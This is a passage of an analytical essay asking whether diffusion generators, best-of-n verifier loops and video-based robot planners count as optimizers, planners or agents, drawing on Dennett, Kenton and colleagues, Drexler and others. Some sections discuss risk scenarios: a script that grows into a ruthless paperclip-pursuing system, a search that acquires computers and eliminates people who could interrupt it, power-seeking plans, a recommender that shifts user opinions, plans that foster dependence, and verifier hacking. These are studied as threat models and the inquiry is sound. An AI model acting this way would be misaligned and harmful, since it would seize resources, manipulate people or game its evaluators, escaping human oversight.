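The same test works on the loop. Suppose the loop stores only the best picture so far, and after twenty draws someone replaces that picture and its score with a poor picture and its low score. The remaining thirty draws repair most of the damage. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of thirty averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.25 for the best of fifty. The loop can't recover if the replacement comes after the last draw, or if someone sets the stored score to one million, because no later picture can beat that score. Flint expects this pattern in systems with separable parts, which often tolerate disturbances to the thing they are optimizing but break when the optimizing machinery is disturbed.

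Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase somewhere else, but no similarly small change to a ball makes it roll to a different spot in its valley. The loop is like the robot, because replacing the verifier, or just reversing the sign of its score, gives the search a different target without breaking it.

Flint classifies a network that recognises faces in one pass as an AI system but not an optimizing system. A diffusion sampler is a harder case because it works by repeated correction. It turns nearly any array of noise into one of a comparatively tiny set of realistic pictures, and Xu and colleagues showed experimentally that random samplers partly remove errors from earlier steps. A small disturbance halfway through would therefore probably lead to a different realistic picture, much as a tree that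 loses a branch still grows to full size in a different shape. A scribble added after the last step would stay, and the network might not correct a disturbance unlike the noise it was trained on. So the generator is probably an optimizing system whose target is a realistic picture that fits the prompt. A buildable bridge is not its target, since undisturbed runs often fail to produce one.

The construction machines fail the test. Unlike the team in Flint's example, they would not notice a missing pier.

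### Beliefs, desires and prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies an observer can use to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. An intentional system is one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way, and for Dennett any such system is a believer in the fullest sense. A later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this holds "whatever its innards". Hubinger and colleagues' definition, by contrast, depends entirely on how the system works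 internally.

Dennett applies the intentional stance to chess computers, thermostats and even lightning, so he would have little reason to exclude the loop. An observer who assumes that the loop wants a high score and has true beliefs about the fifty scores will predict the returned picture every time. But the design stance gives the same prediction without assuming any desires, because the program returns the picture with the highest score. The intentional stance is more useful here for comparing possible goals. A loop that wanted a buildable bridge would reject a picture with a floating deck, while one that wanted a high score would return it if the verifier scored linework highly and the linework was crisp enough. The high-score description predicts actual searches better, including in the building case.

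Treating the generator as wanting to draw what the prompt describes usually predicts the subject of the picture but often not the details. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the best model met every constraint in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The design stance, which treats the generator as producing pictures like those in its training data, explains both its failures and its successes.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each from behaviour alone. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this may count things as agents when they are optimal only by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. An image search can produce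 the same confusion, because a program that always returns version 1 behaves exactly like best-of-n whenever version 1 has the highest score.

Others doubt that any such test can succeed. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behaviour can mislead and that one has to examine the underlying mechanisms. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both behavioural and mechanistic accounts, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents are distinguishable even in principle. The loop is a useful case for this dispute because anyone can read the few lines of code that compare the scores. People who agree on what every line does may still disagree about whether to call the program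 an agent.

### Change the verifier and see what adapts

One could tell best-of-n from a program that always returns version 1 by changing the verifier and running both again. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability

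0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The rock in the pipe would stay as it was if the pipe became wider.

The formal version gives each variable a mechanism, which is the rule that fixes how it depends on the variables feeding into it. An experimenter alters one mechanism, holds the others still and watches whether another one changes in response. Two further checks separate ends from means:

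1. The response must survive when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the altered variable. The mouse passes for the cheese, which it values for its own sake. It fails for the ice, because once its position has no bearing on the cheese, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is.
2. The response must vanish when the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the responding variable. A mouse whose choice had no effect would have no reason to adapt it.

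A variable whose mechanism responds in this way is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a utility, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss image generators, but the test carries over. One way to draw the graph is

noise → images → verdicts → choice → outcome

with a further arrow from images to outcome. The verdicts are the fifty scores, the choice is the number of the returned picture, and the outcome is how good that picture really is. The mechanisms include the generator's weights, the verifier and the rule "take the highest score".

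Replacing a preference model with a measure of brightness changes the scores, but not the generator's weights or the rule "take the highest score". No mechanism responds to the change, so this graph contains no agent. If the verifier were reversed so that good pictures received the lowest scores, an agent that cared about quality and knew of the change would take the lowest score, but the loop would still take the highest and return the worst picture.

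A second graph leaves out the verdicts and defines the outcome as the returned picture's score:

noise → images → choice → outcome

again with an arrow from images to outcome. The verifier is now the mechanism of the outcome, and the choice rule leads directly from fifty pictures to one number. Say that people would like version 37 best and that version 12 is the brightest. With the preference model, the rule picks 37 from this set, and with brightness it picks 12, so the rule itself has changed. Both checks come out positive. Nothing lies downstream of the outcome, so there is nothing to cut. If every picture gets the same score whatever it shows, changing that score from 5 to 6 makes no difference to the choice, provided the loop breaks ties in a fixed way. The choice is therefore a decision and the score its utility. The generator's weights don't respond in this graph either. The part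 that adapts is the combination of the verifier and the comparison.

These graphs describe the same program, and Kenton and colleagues accept that verdicts can depend on which variables a modeller includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision that aims at correct readings. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing the readings instead makes the thermometer the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, and they leave open how to make that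 choice well.

For an image search, the first graph is more informative because it keeps the score separate from the quality. The second graph treats them as the same thing, an assumption that fails in verifier hacking. The two results are compatible if we specify which changes the loop adapts to. It adapts to changes in what earns a high score, but not to changes in what makes a picture good.

In the building case, the outcome is whether the bridge stands. Suppose the riverbed turns out to be soft, so designs with shallow piers now fail. A verifier trained beforehand gives the same scores, so the loop makes the same choice and does not count as an agent under the test. If the verifier received fresh soil measurements, the choice rule could change with the ground, and the loop would pass the test for whatever ground conditions those measurements capture.

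### Whether training counts as part of the system

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. The training process adapts to its environment, while the policy it produces is generally frozen. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

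By that reasoning, the generator together with its training process is also an agent, because training would produce different weights if the objective counted errors in dark areas double. Its goal is to estimate noise accurately, which is also what the generator amortises. The same network, unchanged, now counts as part of an agent only because the observer has included its training.

The verdict on the loop can change in the same way. Engineers who noticed that the scores had been reversed would correct the rule, and engineers who saw piers sink into soft ground would retrain the verifier. If the system includes those engineers, the building case is an agent that aims at standing bridges. But this sets a very low bar, since a bottle cap together with its designer would also pass. This version of the test shows where a system's purpose came from but does little to distinguish the system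 from other products of design.

Training can also continue while a system is in use. In the actor-critic method of reinforcement learning, an actor takes the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic learns to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues identify both as agents. The critic's goal is accurate prediction, and it adapts when actions begin to have different effects. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and it adapts to the world only through the critic. A coarser graph that omits the critic shows a single agent pursuing the reward. An image service that kept retraining its verifier on users' reactions would have much the same structure, with the choice rule as actor and the verifier as critic.

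Such a service might also adapt to its own influence on people. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposed recommender system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, instead of their actual clicks. Earlier researchers had judged the design safe because the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model learns from past user data, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, which in turn changes the recommendations. A verifier that learns from users' choices could create the same feedback loop. If seeing glossy diagrams gradually led people to prefer them, retraining would raise the scores of glossy diagrams.

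### Verdicts on the three cases

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals that adapt to that environment through multi-step planning and execution, and keep a memory of what has happened. The generator alone fails because it is an input-output mapping. The best-of-n loop keeps scores in memory during a run, but it fails because it optimises a fixed target and then stops. The building case has a lasting effect, but it fails because neither the goal nor the plan adapts to the site.

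Under most of the definitions that concern search, the loop counts as an optimizer over pictures. It counts as an agent under fewer definitions. Connecting it to construction machines changes few of these classifications, because in the table's building case the loop can affect the world but receives no information back from the site.

| Definition | Generator alone | Best-of-n loop | Building case |
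|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (internal search for an explicit objective) | Not by design | Yes, over pictures | Yes, over diagrams |
| Planner (search over plans by predicted outcome) | Not by design | No | Only if the verifier predicts outcomes |
| Selection | No | Yes, in one round | Yes, before work starts |
| Control | Loosely, over a noisy picture | No | No, since nothing corrects the work |
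| Optimizing system (returns to its target after a disturbance) | Probably, towards realistic pictures | Yes, until the last draw | Only while searching |
| Direct optimization | No | Yes | Yes, over diagrams |
| Amortised optimization | Yes, for estimating noise | In the generator | In the generator |
| Intentional system | Weakly | Yes, as simple as a thermostat | Yes, with a high score as the goal |
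| Causal test, without training or designers | No | For the score, but not for quality | Not for a standing bridge |
| Causal test, with training and designers | Yes, for estimating noise | Yes | Yes, if the designers respond to failures |
| Strict minimum for an agent | No | No | No |

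## The argument that the whole system is the planner and the generator only proposes

The whole-system view is a claim about planning, so it can be argued before anyone settles what an agent is. The argument has three premises:

1. To plan is to compare alternatives against a goal and keep the best.
2. In a system that generates and verifies, the search loop makes the comparison and the verifier sets the goal.
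3. The generator's proposals do not depend on the goal.

Therefore the system as a whole plans, and the generator does not. The third premise is needed because the other two establish only that one comparison happens in the loop, and a large network might also compare alternatives within its own layers. If the generator's proposals are the same whatever the goal, it cannot have compared anything against that goal.

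The most similar published argument is about language models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a framework in which a language model guesses candidate plans and external critics check them. According to the paper, the model itself can neither plan nor verify. When the critics can check a plan formally, a plan that passes is guaranteed to be correct, however the model produced it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the paper's low assessment of language models, which dates from early 2024.

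### Swapping the parts

Replacing each component in turn supports the argument, because a new verifier changes what the system searches for, while a new generator changes how likely it is to find it. If a verifier that scores brightness replaces one that scores linework, the same generator and the same fifty arrays of noise now yield the brightest bridge diagram. If the original verifier stays and a new generator makes 5 percent of diagrams correct instead of 1 percent, the selection criterion is unchanged, but the chance that fifty diagrams include a correct one rises from 40 to 92 percent.

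The contrast is less clean than it looks. The tilted distribution multiplies the generator's probability p(x) by the verifier's factor exp(λ · r(x)), and the formula gives neither of them a special role. Suppose an engineer replaces generator p₁ with generator p₂, and p₁ could already draw everything that p₂ can. Then

p₂(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) = p₁(x) · exp(λ · [r(x) + (1/λ) · ln(p₂(x)/p₁(x))])

The new generator with the old verifier therefore produces the same distribution as the old generator with an altered verifier. If the new generator produces more arch bridges, the effect is the same as keeping the old generator and having the verifier score arches higher. Someone who saw only the finished pictures could not tell which part the engineer had replaced.

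However, the bonus shrinks as the search gets stronger. If the new generator makes arches eight times as common relative to other bridges, the bonus is (ln 8)/λ, which is 2.1 points when λ is 1 and 0.2 points when λ is 10. The generator's tendencies therefore act much like a second goal in a weak search, but a strong search selects among the pictures the generator can draw almost entirely by the verifier's score.

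### A loop around a model that wants nothing

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between calls and can do no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it returns a short script that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

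The user in the story doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what could happen if they had. Some of the queries produce code that keeps records and coordinates the other programs, and the better-organised branches shut down the rest, producing a system that ruthlessly pursues paperclips. This system grows around the model, which still wants nothing and whose weights never change.

The story illustrates why someone who examined only the model might miss the agent, though as fiction it can't show how likely this is. It also fits the three premises poorly. The original script has no verifier and runs every idea without comparing them, so under the first premise it does not plan. Veedrac still calls it an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model also does more than supply raw material. It offered the script because it could estimate that such a program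 would work, and Veedrac accepts that this involves some reasoning about consequences. The title compares the model's skill at finding good answers to a tiger, and the agent only to the tiger's teeth.

### Danger in the plans themselves

A related argument is that it hardly matters which part runs the search. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring power conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them.

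This argument involves no agent that chooses or acts. Wentworth argues that the space of plans is exponentially large, most plans fail, and the hard part is finding one that works and is also harmless. Someone who asks a question-answering system for a hundred plans therefore shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable. Rob Bensinger argues similarly in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, and pressed a button to carry it out, he thinks it would very probably kill everyone, even if no part of the process wished anybody harm.

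Richard Ngo, whose debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky had prompted the conversation, objected that the argument has the same form with "win a chess game against a grandmaster" in place of "cure cancer". Chess programs search through moves and their consequences, yet they don't seize power. He asked what makes curing cancer dangerous, unlike winning at chess. One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world, and guessed that a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis. The proof found with AI in November 2026 fits that guess. It is weaker evidence that such work doesn't require agents, since the strongest models now often work as agents.

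Other commenters explained the chess case by the program's options. A chess program chooses among legal moves, which don't include drugging the opponent. An image search is similarly limited to pictures. In the building case, the generator, the verifier and the loop are the same, but the candidates include anything that five panels can instruct construction machines to do. Wentworth's argument therefore concerns what the candidates are plans for, and gives little reason to single out one component as the planner.

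Another comment on the dialogue is that even in chess, nobody can write out a full plan before the game, because there are too many possible replies. A system that only outputs plans may find none or run out of time. Otherwise it must either return a plan that relies on a reasoner to respond to events, or ask for new observations and return one step at a time. Similarly, the five panels of the bridge diagram can't cover every way a pier might settle, so somebody on the site has to decide how to respond. If the diagram has the machines run another program to make that decision, that program's goals matter as much as the verifier's.

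### When the search has to be managed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes software that searches until it finds something that meets a programmer's formal criterion of success (quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). If the search methods are sophisticated enough, they may include ways of managing the search itself. The software then plans which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. Such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the work. At this point, Bostrom says, the machine may begin to seem less like a tool and more like an agent.

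Image searches already control their own computation in a rudimentary way. The scheduler of Cao and colleagues distributes computation over the denoising steps, and a tree search selects which branch to explore next. But both select from options a programmer has defined, and those options don't include obtaining another computer. If this kind of agency developed in an image search, it would probably appear first in the part that allocates resources, which favours the whole-system view.

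Branwen argues that there will be pressure in that direction, because systems that choose their own data and computations can outperform those that don't. His short proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. By the same reasoning, the best possible adaptive search can't be worse than best-of-n, since it could always ignore the earlier scores. But a particular adaptive search can be worse. In comparisons on images, Rawal and colleagues found that when search time was limited, plain best-of-n did better than three searches that used scores to decide what to try next.

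Bostrom concludes that if a tool needs a powerful internal search, it may be better to design it openly as an agent, so that programmers can see which criteria will determine its output. Eric Drexler, who proposed an "open agency" model while at the University of Oxford, would instead split the work among separate systems. Generative models propose plans, several independent critics help select among them, and other systems carry out the chosen steps within limits on time and budget. People can inspect the plans between these stages. Drexler gives Stable Diffusion as an example of a generative model that works from prompts.

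Drexler notes that his architecture describes roles, and that a single highly capable model could fill any or all of them. The same qualification applies to the whole-system view. A diagram that labels one box "proposals" shows what the system uses that model for, but not what the model can do.

### Filters and photo editors also select

Too many things count as planning under the first premise. A magazine's photo editor might look through fifty photographs of a bridge, compare them against what the cover needs and keep the best. She has done everything the premise requires, but she hasn't planned the photograph or the bridge. A filter that lets small stones through and holds back large ones also nearly meets the premise, if we describe its goal as collecting small stones.

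Holden Karnofsky's description of Google Maps, which Branwen also quotes, suggests a better condition. The software considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. This has the same structure as best-of-n, yet most people would call it planning a route. Unlike the photo editor's candidates, a route is a course of action, and its score is a forecast of what will happen if the driver takes it.

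If we narrow the first premise accordingly, so that planning means comparing courses of action by their predicted results, Google Maps still counts as planning but the photo editor no longer does. This definition classifies image searches the same way as the one from Hubinger and colleagues. Plain best-of-n isn't planning, and the building case is planning only if the verifier predicts whether the bridge will stand.

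Searches that score clean-image estimates have a better claim to be planning under the narrower premise, because those scores forecast how each half-finished picture will turn out. Such a search plans in a modest sense, though its courses of action are sequences of denoising steps and the result it predicts is a score. Better forecasts of whether the bridge deck will be drawn touching its piers would make the search better at planning pictures, but it still wouldn't be planning a bridge.

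Even with this change, the premise may exclude too much. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders making decisions under pressure seldom compare options. An experienced commander usually recognises the type of situation, thinks of one workable response, imagines how it would go and carries it out unless he sees a problem. It would be odd to say that he had no plan because he considered only one response. If planning can consist of producing a single good option and checking it, a generator may be planning even when no alternatives are visible.

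Karnofsky's example also separates planning from agency. In it, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. So even showing that the whole system plans would not show that it is an agent. Branwen doubts that the line is so sharp in practice. Drivers follow the routes that Google Maps suggests, this changes the traffic, and the service collects data on the result. The software and its users together therefore act on the roads and receive feedback.

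### Whose goal the verifier represents

The second premise places the goal in the verifier, but a person chose the verifier, so perhaps that person is the real agent and the software only an instrument. This is plausible as an account of responsibility but needs more support as an account of planning, because one party can set a goal while another works out how to reach it. For example, when a client asks an architect for the brightest possible house, the architect still designs it.

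A stronger version of the objection is that the person and the software together form the system. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. They say Otto believes a museum is at the address in his notebook even before he looks it up, just as someone with an ordinary memory would before recalling it.

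This argument is a natural one to make about image searches because the verifier often does a job that people used to do. A person who looks through fifty diagrams and keeps one is comparing alternatives. If a preference model trained on her past choices picks the same diagram, it does the same job, and by Clark and Chalmers's principle it could be part of her own planning.

Their conditions for the notebook are demanding, though. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without hesitation. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are less sure that this is necessary. A designer who uses the same search every day and accepts its choice without looking may satisfy the first three conditions. One who examines every result and rejects floating decks treats the search more like an adviser, so careful supervision weakens the case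 for including it in her mind. That fourth condition is harder to satisfy, because she may have picked an aesthetic predictor for its name without accepting its tendency to overrate stylised pictures.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, by contrast, argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. They require an agent to represent its surroundings, have motivations and act on both. A company or a court can meet these conditions through its procedures, even if no member holds all of the group's views. This helps the whole-system view because it shows that one can attribute planning to a system without finding a planner among its parts.

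List and Pettit also show why the procedures matter. If three judges vote separately on several connected questions, each judge can be consistent while the majority's answers contradict one another. An ensemble verifier that goes by average rank, like that of Ma and colleagues, faces a related difficulty. Suppose that two scorers prefer bridge A to bridge B and the third prefers B to A. If these are the only candidates, A wins with an average rank of 1.33, against 1.67 for B. Now the generator draws two more bridges, C and D:

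| Bridge | First scorer | Second scorer | Third scorer | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now wins, although no scorer's assessment of A and B has changed and neither new bridge came close to winning. The system's choice between A and B therefore depends on what else the generator happened to draw. This makes the second premise false for this ensemble, because the verifier alone doesn't determine the goal. A verifier that gives each picture a single score, independent of the other candidates, avoids the problem.

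Goals can also enter without anyone choosing them. *Tools versus agents* points out that a system may rate a plan more highly if the system itself will oversee it, because such plans work better. A search for good plans would then favour those that keep people coming back for advice, even if the system has no preferences. In the building case, a verifier that forecasts whether a bridge will stand could have this effect if diagrams that include the panel "photograph the site and search again" tend to lead to sounder bridges. An engineer who asked only for a sound bridge would then become increasingly dependent on the search.

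The generator may also help write the goal. In the LLM-Modulo framework, language models help users complete their specifications and help experts build the task models that some critics use. If one model proposes both the plans and the standards for judging them, the external critics are less independent of it than the second premise assumes.

### Once the prompt states the goal

The third premise is false for every text-to-image generator if the goal includes what the prompt describes. Changing "a bridge in five stages" to "a cathedral in five stages" changes all fifty proposals before a verifier scores them. Drexler's open agency model depends on this, because its generative models receive goals as prompts, which may also contain budget limits or sketches of earlier plans.

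Defenders of the argument can restate the premise to say that, for a given prompt, the generator's proposals do not depend on the verifier. This holds for best-of-n and for each denoising step in a search that resamples. It does not hold under gradient guidance, and it can fail for a generator trained on the verifier's scores.

The restated premise supports a weaker conclusion, that the generator isn't comparing alternatives against the verifier's score, since it never receives the score. The generator might still compare alternatives against the prompt. That might not matter much when the verifier measures brightness, because matching the prompt and being bright are unrelated goals. But VQAScore measures whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, so the prompt already gives the generator nearly the same goal that the verifier applies.

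A system can respond to a stated goal without planning. A photo library's search engine returns pictures of bridges for one query and cathedrals for another, but it only looks up existing pictures. The failure of the third premise therefore leaves a gap in the argument without showing that the generator is a planner. Filling that gap would take evidence about what happens inside the network.

### Ten bits against fifty thousand

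Another objection is based on how much each part contributes. Under the limits on best-of-n, choosing the best of 1,000 pictures contributes at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for any one picture, and at most 8.5 bits on average over the winners.

The generator's contribution is far larger. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. If each takes one of 256 values at random, it needs 8 bits, and the whole picture needs 98,304. In *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021), Kingma, Salimans and colleagues report that their model needs 3.40 bits per number for ImageNet photographs of this size. The difference is

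(8 − 3.40) × 12,288 ≈ 56,500 bits

The model therefore makes a typical photograph about 2^56,500 times as likely as random pixels would. To have the same effect, a search through random pixels would need a number of candidates roughly 17,000 digits long. By this measure, the generator contributes more than 5,000 times as much as the loop, so it seems wrong to call the loop the essential part of the planner.

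The reply is that only bits that vary with the goal count as pursuing it. The generator's bias toward natural images over random pixels is the same whether the verifier rewards brightness, linework or a supported bridge deck. This bias makes every goal easier to reach without favouring any one of them.

Information theory can make this reply precise. Choose a verifier at random from some collection, run the search with a fixed prompt, and measure how much the returned picture reveals about which verifier it was. This quantity is the mutual information I(V; X) between the verifier V and the picture X. In best-of-n, the verifier affects only which of the n candidates the loop returns, so

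I(V; X) ≤ log₂ n

The generator's 56,500 bits don't contribute to this quantity, since the candidates are the same for every verifier. The quantity also can't exceed the information needed to specify the verifier. With two possible verifiers, it is at most 1 bit, however long the search runs. The amount of goal-directed selection in a system therefore depends partly on the range of goals being considered.

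But the same measure applies to prompts, and there it favours the generator. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a prompt of a hundred letters carries about 100 bits. A picture can't reveal more than that about its prompt, but if the generator follows prompts well, the picture might reveal a good part of it. If it revealed 50 bits, matching that by selection alone would take about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion, pictures from a generator without prompts. So when the prompt states the goal, most of the bits that vary with the goal may come from the generator rather than from selection.

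This doesn't establish that the generator is the planner either. A jukebox with 1,024 records turns 10 bits of button presses into a choice of music without planning anything. Counting bits measures how strongly the output depends on the goal, but not whether that dependence comes from comparing alternatives, looking up an answer or following a habit learned in training.

The count is a better measure of how much the prompt leaves for the loop to do. If a fraction p of the generator's diagrams for a prompt are correct, restricting the output to correct ones takes −log₂ p bits, which is 4.3 bits when 5 percent are correct and 6.6 bits when 1 percent are. If a buildable five-stage bridge turns up once in a million attempts, restricting the output takes 20 bits, and a search through 1,000 diagrams can supply at most half of them. Those 20 bits are a tiny share of the information in the picture,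 but they determine whether the deck is supported.

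## When the generated pictures are of actions: planning by searching over video

The narrower definition of planning requires comparing courses of action by their predicted results, which an ordinary image search does not do. Some robot systems do this with much the same machinery. They generate short videos of what might happen next, score them, and have a robot carry out the actions in the best one. The whole-system view is easiest to defend for these systems.

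### One expansion of the tree

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Video Language Planning*, describe such a system and test it on tasks such as pushing blocks around a table. It starts from a camera image and an instruction, for example to arrange the blocks in a line. A search loop then calls on three functions:

- The **proposer**, a vision-language model, reads the image and the instruction and suggests a next action in words.
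- The **video model** receives the image and one suggested action, and draws 16 frames of what would follow.
- The **value function**, again a vision-language model, looks at the last frame and estimates how many robot steps remain until the task is done. It learned this from recordings of finished tasks.

Suppose the value function estimates that the current image is 120 steps from a finished line. The proposer suggests four actions, such as pushing the blue cube to the centre. The video model generates four videos of each action, because the same push can turn out differently, so the loop has 16 videos to compare. If the estimates for their last frames range from 100 to 130 steps, the loop adds the video with the lowest estimate to the plan. The last frame of that video is the starting image for the next expansion.

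The loop extends two plans side by side, and every five expansions it replaces the worse plan with a copy of the better one. A full plan of 16 expansions requires 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 short videos and takes about half an hour. A separate controller then turns the frames of the chosen plan into robot movements.

At each expansion, the loop also discards any video that lowers the estimate by more than 50 steps, such as one that ends with an estimate of 40, because so large a drop in one video is implausible. Without this rule, the search could favour videos in which a block teleports to where it is needed, or in which the last frame hides the unfinished part of the job.

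The teleporting block is an error in the video, which shows something the robot's push would not cause. The value function may correctly score the last frame as a nearly finished line, so "verifier hacking" does not quite describe the failure. In an image search, an impossible scene is a fault only if someone wanted a possible one. But a video used for planning is a forecast, so the search can exploit the generator's errors as well as the verifier's.

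### Success with and without search

Du and colleagues compared their system with two simpler ones in simulation. UniPi, an earlier method, generates a video directly from the whole instruction. The other keeps the proposer and the video model but drops the value function, so it can't compare candidates. The first three columns of figures give the share of 50 generated videos that showed the task completed. The last column gives the share of 50 trials in which the simulated robot, using the full search, completed the task.

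| Task | One video from the instruction (%) | Step by step, no scoring (%) | Full search (%) | Robot completes the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks to an area | 2 | 10 | 58 | 64 |
| Group blocks by colour | 4 | 42 | 98 | 92 |
| Make a line | 2 | 8 | 66 | 16 |

Breaking the task into steps helped with grouping, but most of the gain on the other two tasks came from comparing candidates. Larger searches also did better. On the line task, success rose from 4 percent with one candidate per step to 22 percent with 16, and to 56 percent when the loop kept two plans instead of one.

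The video figures are based on a lenient standard. People who watched the videos counted one as a success if any frame showed the goal, so a video with a teleporting block could pass. The robot's results are a better test, and they are far lower for the line task. However, the two columns measure different plans, because during execution the system planned only two videos ahead, carried out the first, took a new camera image and planned again. UniPi completed between 0 and 4 percent of the tasks on the robot, so the search still made a large difference.

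The parts support the whole-system view to different degrees. The video model is given only the next suggested action, not the overall instruction, so the goal affects its forecasts only through that suggestion. The proposer is given the instruction, and on the grouping task its suggestions led to the goal in 42 percent of videos even without scoring. The proposer and the value function are also the same network, a 12-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained to do both jobs, so "proposer" and "verifier" are names for roles here, as in Drexler's architecture.

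### Denoising a whole trajectory

An earlier system almost entirely removes the separation between proposing and planning. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model called Diffuser on recorded behaviour instead of pictures. It outputs an array in which each column holds the state of the system at one moment and the action taken then. Diffuser starts from noise and denoises all the columns together, so the first action can depend on the last.

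Diffuser can plan for a reward or a destination. For a reward, a second model predicts the total reward of a noisy trajectory, and its gradient shifts every denoising step, as gradient guidance does for pictures. For a destination, the program writes the known start and end into the array after each denoising step, and the model fills in the path between them, just as an image editor fills in a missing region around fixed pixels. With reward guidance, the controller carries out the first action of the finished trajectory and then generates a new trajectory from the resulting state.

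The destination method worked best in mazes, where the only reward comes from reaching the goal, which can take hundreds of steps. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, Diffuser scored between 113.9 and 123.0 in three mazes. The best earlier learning method scored between 34.9 and 58.6, and a conventional planner that knew the maze's true dynamics scored at most 33.2. On simulated walking and running tasks with reward guidance, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as the strongest earlier methods.

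The goal still comes from outside the generator, and in this respect Diffuser supports the whole-system view. Janner and colleagues used one trained Diffuser model for three block-stacking tasks and changed only the guidance. It scored between 45.6 and 58.9 out of 100 on these tasks. Only one of the two rival methods scored above zero, and only on one task.

The maze experiments are harder to reconcile with the view that planning requires comparing alternatives. Diffuser generated one path between two fixed points, and the controller followed it to the end. No verifier scored the path, and no loop compared it with others. On this view, Diffuser did not plan its route, which is a strange conclusion about a system that worked out a route and followed it to its destination. Like the example of Klein's fire commanders, this is a reason to doubt that the comparison has to be visible from outside.

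Janner and colleagues also tested Diffuser purely as a forecaster inside a conventional planner. On the walking tasks, this did no better than acting at random. They conclude that Diffuser succeeds because it joins forecasting and planning, not because its forecasts are more accurate. They also note that when forecasting and planning are separate, a powerful planner tends to find plans that exploit the forecaster's mistakes, as a plan with teleporting blocks would.

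### One search method for pictures, mazes and robots

Since diffusion models can generate both pictures and trajectories, the same search can run on either. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that combines local search with tree search. Local search alternates between following the verifier's gradient at one noise level and adding then removing a little noise, which pulls the sample back towards the generator's usual output. Tree search either denoises several samples in parallel and favours the best, or denoises one sample until its score falls below a threshold, then adds noise to return to an earlier noise level and tries again.

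| Domain | What the generator produces | What the verifier scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
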